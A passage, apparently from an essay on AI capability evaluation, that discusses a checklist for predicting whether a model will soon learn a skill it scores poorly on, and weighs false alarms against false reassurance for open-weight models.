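| Can an outsider get training data? | Yes, about 14 million tokens | Little, but perhaps enough |
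| Can a computer mark attempts? | Yes, by running the program | Practice by trial and error is possible |
| How large is the model? | 32 billion parameters | It can probably learn from few examples |

The answers all suggest that the low score wouldn't last. Further pre-training and added instruction-following did raise it to about a third. This example illustrates the checklist but doesn't test it, because the outcome was already known. Nobody has measured how often the checklist leads to a wrong prediction. Researchers could do so by applying it to older models before looking at what later training achieved.

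The checklist would produce false alarms when a skill depends on something the checklist doesn't cover. In early 2025, for example, computer use seemed similar to programming, and software could grade the attempts, but models still struggled to click in the right place. The laboratory trial with novices similarly suggests that knowing a procedure isn't always enough to carry it out.

A prediction that a model is unlikely to learn a skill can give false reassurance if circumstances change after the evaluation. An evaluator may consider a skill out of reach because it has no public training data, but someone can then create that data, as Yang, Lieret and colleagues did cheaply for software repair. The evaluator may also misjudge how close the skill is to one the model already has, because they don't notice that the two share a method.

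A false alarm is also easier to correct than false comfort. An evaluator who suspects a false alarm can fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples and test it again. False comfort about an open-weight model may be discovered only after other people have downloaded copies.
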